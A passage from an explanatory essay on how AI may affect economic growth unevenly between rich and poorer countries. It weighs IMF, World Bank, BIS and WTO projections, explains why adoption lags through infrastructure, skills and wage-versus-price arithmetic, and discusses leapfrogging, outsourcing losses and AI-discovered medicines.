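In the paper's high-growth case, AI raises world output by nearly 4% and American output by 5.6% over ten years. In its low-growth case, the gains are 1.3% and 1.9%. Advanced economies gain roughly twice as much as low-income countries. When the researchers halve access to AI for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China, the United States gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries narrows the gap but does not close it.

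The unequal result follows largely from the formula, which assumes that less exposed and less prepared countries benefit less. The model then estimates how trade and investment spread the gains, but it can't test that assumption. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, covers 56 economies and 16 industries. It also combines exposure with readiness and finds that rich countries are likely to gain more in the short run. Its measure of each industry's exposure comes from American data, although work at a market stall in Lagos is very different from work at a supermarket chain in Ohio. The two papers agree partly because they share an assumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

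The IMF paper's gains are also modest, at an extra 4% over ten years, or about 0.4% a year. Cerutti and colleagues discuss the size of the benchmark boost in relation to estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, which treat AI as a tool for some tasks. The paper's results are of little use for predicting the effects of machines that could do most work unaided.

The World Bank's higher estimates are for potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain without overheating. The table shows averages for the 2020s, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

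| | Without AI's boost | Most optimistic AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.2% a year | 3.6% a year |
| Emerging and developing economies | 4.1% a year | 4.9% a year |
| Difference in growth | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Time for poorer countries' output to double relative to rich countries' | 25 years | 56 years |

In this scenario, AI adds three times as much to growth in advanced economies as in poorer countries. Poorer countries still grow faster and continue to catch up, but at less than half the speed. Incomes per person would converge even more slowly, because populations are growing faster in many poorer countries. In the least optimistic case, AI raises growth in advanced economies by only 0.1 percentage points, and convergence hardly changes.

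These estimates are based on current patterns of AI use. About two thirds of the gap in productivity gains arises because advanced economies adopt AI much more widely, and that part could shrink if poorer countries caught up. The figures are harder to accept as averages for this decade, because the World Bank published them in August 2026, when two thirds of the decade had passed. To raise the decade's average by 2.4 points in the time left, AI would have to add about seven points a year. The figures make more sense as an annual boost that starts at an unknown date.

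The World Trade Organization projects that AI will raise world output by 12% to 13% by 2040, as Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025) reported. Spread over 15 years, that is about 0.8% a year, twice the rate in the IMF paper's high-growth case. But as with the 115% output test, rich countries could account for most of the growth, so 2040 can't be taken as a forecast for poorer countries.

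### Scenarios without probabilities

In October 2024, 30 economists, policy specialists and forecasters met in Boston for the Threshold 2030 conference. The organisers described three levels of AI capability in 2030, ranging from improved versions of existing models to systems that outperform people at all cognitive work. For most exercises, participants had to set aside their own views about which level was likely. For the highest level, they imagined unemployment of up to 40%.

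The 40% figure is conditional, so quoting it as a prediction is misleading. Participants also forecast what they actually expected to happen. Their figures for world unemployment and median income in 2030 were fairly close to conventional estimates, and they expected AI to have spread only to a limited extent worldwide by then.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five scenarios but does not assess how likely they are. Two of them, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", have the same score for AI capability in 2030. Adoption scores 1 out of 5 in the first and about 3 in the second, where developers in many countries compete and businesses turn to cheaper open models. The two scenarios illustrate how much the date of wide use can vary even when AI reaches a given capability at the same time.

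The Government Office for Science's five scenarios focus on the consequences for Britain. In one, countries integrate AI at different speeds, which causes large and sudden shifts in economic power between them. The office expects barriers to adoption in all five, but it assigns the scenarios no probabilities, so they can't be used to estimate how long a country is likely to lag behind others.

### Causes of the country lag

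People using an AI system on a distant server still need electricity, a device and a connection. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access, according to the World Bank. Some services partly work around these limits by answering voice calls or text messages, because many more people in poorer countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. Others run offline, such as Nuru, a phone application that diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did. These tools may reach farmers long before fast internet does, but hospitals can't use them to manage their records.

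Language and local conditions cause further delay because a few languages and countries dominate AI training data. A medical tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned the habits of doctors in rich countries. A screening tool for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. Developers can correct such faults with local data and testing, which costs far less than building a new model. But they may have to repeat the work for each country and use, and a small, poor market gives them little commercial reason to do it.

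Skills affect what people gain from a tool once they have it. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser meant to make up for missing expertise. Businesses that were already doing well improved, but weaker ones did worse, because owners with fewer business skills tended to adopt generic advice that didn't suit them. Better schools will raise skills only slowly. The World Bank reports that 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa could not read and understand a simple text in 2024, and many of those children will still be working in 2070.

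Institutions matter most for public services. Kenya's judiciary uses AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which requires usable records of both. In many developing countries, government records are scattered across PDF manuals, legal documents, old computer systems and what staff know. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, including only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda. The lack of a strategy suggests that a government has barely begun to prepare, though having one is only weak evidence of readiness because the government may not act on it.

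The mix of jobs also limits what AI can do at first. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Most of these businesses are in farming, retail and hospitality. Software can give farmers better weather forecasts but can't harvest their crops. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, concludes that poorer countries risk benefiting less because they have few knowledge-intensive services.

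The mix of jobs can't explain most of the current gap in AI use, though. The World Bank calculates that internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, while exposure to AI is only three times as high.

### When AI becomes cheaper than a low-paid worker

Low wages give employers less reason to automate, and the resulting delay is easier to calculate than the others. Suppose AI does an hour of clerical work for $20, which is also what a clerk in Toronto earns. A clerk in Dhaka earns $1, so AI has to become 20 times cheaper to compete there. The wait is

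years = ln(ratio of wages) ÷ ln(factor by which the price falls each year)

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A 20-fold fall would take 1.3 years at the faster rate (ln 20 ÷ ln 10) and 1.9 years at the slower rate.

| Wages lower by a factor of | Price falls 10 times a year | Price falls 5 times a year | Price halves each year |
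|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 years | 1.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 20 | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 50 | 1.7 years | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |

The fast price declines apply to a fixed standard of performance. The price of a completed task may no longer be falling, because newer systems often take many more steps and use more computing power to solve a problem. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the main coding tool per pull request rose about 12-fold in nine months. The developers were using stronger models and may have given them harder work, so this doesn't prove that any particular task became more expensive. But customers who always want the best system may pay more even as older abilities become very cheap.

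A firm in Dhaka could then afford the AI that a firm in Toronto used a year or two earlier, but not what the Toronto firm uses now. Low wages would only briefly delay the Dhaka firm's adoption of any one capability, but the delay would recur with each new generation of AI, so the firm would remain behind.

The calculation also assumes that the whole cost of using AI falls. Suppose $2 of the $20 pays for things that don't get cheaper, such as a backup generator and someone to connect the AI system to the firm's records. The total then can't fall below $2, so AI never becomes cheaper than the clerk who earns $1, although the same $2 hardly matters in Toronto.

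If AI prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, low wages alone can explain a lag of at most about two and a half years for software, even where wages are 50 times lower. A lag of 10 or 20 years would have to come mainly from poor electricity supply, records, skills and institutions, all of which improve much more slowly than AI prices fall. The existing lag of roughly three to four and a half years in the number of users also suggests that factors other than low wages matter more, since many chatbots have free versions. Low wages could delay the use of robots for longer, because robots are physical goods and their prices may fall more slowly. If its price fell by 10% a year, a robot would take 28 years to become 20 times cheaper.

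Low wages are less of a barrier to adopting AI where there is no worker to replace. In a district without a doctor, the alternative to an AI diagnosis is no diagnosis. Poorer countries might therefore use AI to extend medical care and farming advice well before firms find it worthwhile to automate clerical jobs.

### Leapfrogging or divergence?

Many countries adopted mobile phones without ever building a full landline network. Economists call this leapfrogging, and some hope AI will allow more of it. One early sign comes from Nigeria, where the World Bank found that 21% of firms that still kept mainly handwritten records were using AI in some form, mostly chatbots on mobile phones. Those firms had started using AI without first adopting ordinary business software. Freely available models also let local developers build on work that cost others billions of dollars.

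Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI may concentrate profits in rich countries and close off poorer countries' old routes to growth, which suggests that the gap between rich and poor countries would widen. The most important of those routes was making exports with cheap labour. Suppose the labour in a shirt costs $4 in a rich country and $0.50 in a poor one, and shipping costs $1. Making the shirt in the poor country saves $2.50. If robots cut the rich country's cost to $1, importing the shirt costs $0.50 more than making it at home. The poor country loses the factory even though its wages haven't changed, and the gains go to the robots' owners and people who buy shirts.

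The argument depends on machines that can replace factory workers cheaply. Today's language models can't do that, so the argument applies more to capable robots than to the AI behind the World Bank's exposure estimates. Its point about profits is already relevant, because a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced systems. The largest American AI companies expected to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds the annual output of many developing countries.

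Leapfrogging and divergence could happen together. A Kenyan farmer may get expert advice that no government could have provided, while average incomes in rich countries rise faster than in Kenya. Evidence from firms suggests that access alone won't prevent divergence. In a survey of firms with at least five employees, 20% in six developing countries had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. For more advanced uses, such as agents and automated workflows, the figures were 10% and 24%. In China, the firms that gained most were already highly productive and in regions with good infrastructure and competitive markets. Earlier technologies also reached poorer countries with shorter and shorter delays, but people there used them less intensively.

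Over the next decade, AI will probably add less to incomes in most poorer countries than in rich ones, even if it greatly improves particular services. The longer-term outcome is less certain, because much of the projected gap comes from differences in adoption, which poorer countries can reduce.

### Effects that don't wait for local use

AI can affect a country before that country's own firms use it. In the earlier bookkeeping example, Canadian firms use the AI system widely from 2033 and Bangladeshi firms from 2045. An accounting firm in Dhaka with Canadian clients could lose most of its work around 2033. For exporters of services, the timing depends on the deployment lag in their customers' countries.

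The Philippines is especially exposed, with about 1.3 million people working in call centres and other outsourced services. The evidence of job losses so far is mixed. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, most sharply in occupations that AI can easily replace. But according to the World Bank, some studies suggest AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect.

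After ChatGPT launched, AI reduced job postings in South Asia by an estimated 1.6% across all firms, and by more at firms with international connections. Monthly listings for the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily replace fell by about 20%. Job postings measure hiring rather than employment, so existing staff may have kept their jobs, but fewer openings would still hurt young graduates in countries where good jobs are already scarce.

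The same demand from abroad can create work. Developing countries supply about half of world exports of the products used to build AI systems, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. A factory worker in Malaysia can therefore benefit from the AI boom without using AI tools. Most low-income countries have no such industry, but they could still face higher energy prices if data centres raise world demand for fuel.

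Medicines could bring larger benefits to the poorest countries. Suppose the drug in the earlier example, which AI finds in 2028 and a regulator first approves in 2036, treats malaria. A clinic in Malawi could use the tablets without having any AI. A patent filed in 2028 would normally expire in 2048, after which other manufacturers could sell cheap copies. If the company licensed those manufacturers earlier, or donors paid for the drug, patients in Malawi might get it soon after 2036. The clinic would still need a reliable supply and someone to prescribe the tablets, as it does for existing malaria drugs.
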